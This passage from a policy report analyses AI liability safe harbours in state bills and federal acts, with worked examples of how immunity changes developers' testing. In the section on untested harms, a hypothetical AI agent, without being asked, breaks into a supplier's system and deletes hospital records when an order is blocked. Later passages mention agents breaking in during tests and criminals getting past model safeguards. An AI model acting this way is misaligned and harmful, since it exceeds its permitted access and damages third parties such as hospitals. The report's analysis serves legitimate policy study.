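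Because the immunity starts at $1 billion, a developer could save money by causing more damage. A careless developer would owe the full amount if its agent did $900 million of damage, but nothing if it did $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought the bill set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. The bill never left committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which lists its last action as 22 May 2026.

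| Law or bill | Protection | What the developer does in return | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Passes an approved verifier's checks | Passed in 2026, pilot starts in October 2027 |
| California, SB 813 | Evidence, not conclusive | Has an audit to a recognised standard | Signed in September 2026 |
| Ohio, HB 628 | Presumption against liability | Passes a licensed verifier's checks | In committee in May 2026 |
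| SAFETY Act | Cap at the required insurance, plus a presumed defence if certified | Passes a federal review and buys insurance | In force since 2002 |
| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional use | Publishes a model card, specification and warnings | Introduced in June 2025 |
| Illinois, SB 3444 | Immunity for the largest accidents | Publishes and follows its own protocol, or uses an alternative route | Stalled in May 2026 |

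### Whether protection leads to more testing

Supporters argue that developers will test more if testing brings legal certainty. Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, calls the help in court a "meaningful market incentive" for companies to volunteer. Fathom takes no corporate donations, including from frontier developers.

A statute has the advantage of letting a developer know in advance how much testing is enough, whereas a court decides only after an accident. In the earlier example, a developer with $3 billion in assets ran only $20 million of tests under strict liability, but ran the full $60 million when courts treated the full set as reasonable care. Legislators could produce the same effect by statute, without waiting for court rulings.

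The size of the effect depends on how much the developer has to lose. Suppose a law gives complete immunity to any developer that runs all $60 million of tests. As before, an accident does $10 billion of damage, and the chance of one is 2 per cent after $20 million of tests and 1 per cent after the full set.

| Developer's assets | Tests without the law | Tests with the law | Victims' expected unpaid losses without the law | Victims' expected unpaid losses with the law |
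|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20m | $20m | $180m | $180m |
| $3 billion | $20m | $60m | $140m | $100m |
| $10 billion | $60m | $60m | $0 | $100m |

The law does not change how much the smallest developer tests. That developer can lose at most $1 billion, so stopping at the middle level costs it an expected $40 million, while the full set would cost $60 million even with immunity. The richest developer would run the full set anyway, so immunity only shifts $100 million in expected damages from that developer to the victims.

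The developer with $3 billion tests more under the law, and its potential victims are better off on average because accidents are half as common, even though victims recover nothing when one happens. The law has this effect only on developers with between $2 billion and $4 billion to lose. For developers with less, immunity is worth less than the $40 million that the extra tests cost. Developers with more would run those tests even without immunity.

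The largest frontier developers have far more than $4 billion, so immunity would probably be mostly a gift to them if they expected to pay for all the harm they cause. But they may not expect to. If victims would win only 30 per cent of their cases, a rich developer expects to pay $3 billion after a $10 billion accident, so it behaves like the developer in the middle row. A safe harbour is therefore most useful where lawsuits are a moderate threat. If courts become more willing to hold developers liable, the case for a safe harbour weakens.

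Protection can also change how developers treat bad test results. Without it, a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous results, because a record of one may help a victim win a lawsuit. Under Ohio's bill, a developer that finds a new risk keeps its protection by telling the verifier, but a developer that never looks for new risks has nothing to disclose. The RISE Act has the same weakness, because its 30-day deadline for updating documents starts only when the developer "discovers" a serious failure.

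Immunity is a poor way to encourage tests beyond the required set. Suppose another $30 million of tests would reduce the chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A developer liable for the full $10 billion in damages would run them because they would save it $60 million in expected damages, but a developer with complete immunity would save nothing. Legislators can avoid this by limiting the protection to harms the verifier checked for, as Connecticut's law and Ohio's bill do.

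States can require checks of AI developers without protecting them from lawsuits, as Illinois has done with its compulsory audits. Supporters of offering protection in return for testing would then have to show that voluntary verification finds dangers that a compulsory audit misses.

### When a certified model causes a harm that nobody tested for

Suppose a verifier checks whether a model refuses to help users write malicious software, and the model passes. Six months later, a delivery company uses the model as an agent. When a supplier's system blocks one of the company's orders, the agent breaks in and deletes records that dozens of hospitals need, causing $1.2 billion in damage. Nobody tested whether the model would attack a system without being asked to, though a careful developer would have.

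In Connecticut, the developer could not mention its verification, because the state had approved the verifier to check only whether the AI helps with malicious software. The hospitals would have to prove negligence in the ordinary way. In California, the jury might hear about an audit but could give it little weight if the audit covered something else.

In Ohio, the result would depend on the wording of the verifier's licence. If the licence covered "misuse by users", the presumption would not apply. If it covered "cyberattacks", the hospitals would lose unless they could prove one of the six kinds of misconduct, which do not include careless testing. The developer would therefore argue that the verifier had checked for this kind of harm. If it had, the attorney general would have to revoke its licence, so the verifier would have a reason to side with the hospitals.

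Under the Illinois bill, the developer would probably owe nothing. The damage is above $1 billion, the agent acted without human direction, and a person who broke into the supplier's system would have committed a crime. The developer was careless but not reckless. The bill requires a protocol for testing reasonably foreseeable critical harms, so the hospitals might argue that the protocol was inadequate because it left this one out. But the bill requires only a high-level summary of the developer's procedures, so that argument would be difficult. The RISE Act would not protect the developer because a delivery company is not a licensed professional, and the SAFETY Act would not because this was not an act of terrorism.

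The objection that tests miss new dangers therefore applies strongly to the Illinois bill and weakly to Connecticut's law. How strongly it applies to Ohio's bill depends on how precisely the attorney general defines each risk. Narrow definitions protect victims better but give developers less reason to seek verification. Until an accident happened, developers and verifiers would both prefer broad definitions.

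Victims can also go unpaid when the tests did cover the danger. Suppose criminals get past the model's safeguards in a new way and use the model to write malicious software. In Ohio, the developer would be protected if it had been honest with its verifier, and the criminals would be unlikely to pay. The vaccine scheme also limits lawsuits, but it compensates people from a fund. None of the state measures sets up a fund or requires insurance.

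### What the Treasury refused and what developers requested

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI developers a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he called legal responsibility the best safeguard and urged both houses of Congress not to consider a waiver. He repeated the point on CNBC, saying that developers were warning of a possible extinction-level event while asking to be relieved of liability for it. Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

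Bessent's description of the developers' request was only partly accurate. In his essay earlier that month, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked on voluntary standards. He presumably meant a waiver from antitrust law, because rivals that agree to slow their work could face antitrust claims. Such a waiver would not reduce developers' liability to people injured by a model. Federal officials could promise not to bring antitrust cases, but Congress would probably have to act to prevent private antitrust suits.

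But OpenAI had supported the Illinois bill that would have removed liability for some of the worst accidents. Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. According to Fortune, it would require developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and would make them liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Bessent's accusation therefore fits OpenAI's position in Illinois much better than it fits Amodei's essay.

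The administration wants to rely on existing law instead. Eastland reports that David Sacks shares Bessent's view, and that President Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not specify a penalty.

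Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. Hacking laws, for example, mostly punish intentional break-ins. If an agent breaks into a company's computers during a test, prosecutors may not be able to show that anyone at the developer intended it.

Even without an exemption from liability, a developer can go bankrupt before it has paid its victims, or limit by contract what it owes its customers. Liability helps least in Bessent's example of an extinction-level event, because nobody would be left to sue. His argument is much stronger for accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim survives and the developer can afford to pay.

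Bessent's refusal does not stop the states, which make most American injury law. Ohio could still pass its proposed presumption, and courts there would have to apply it to claims under Ohio law unless Congress overrode it. His position matters more for federal proposals, such as the RISE Act and the plans to give verified developers a safe harbour.
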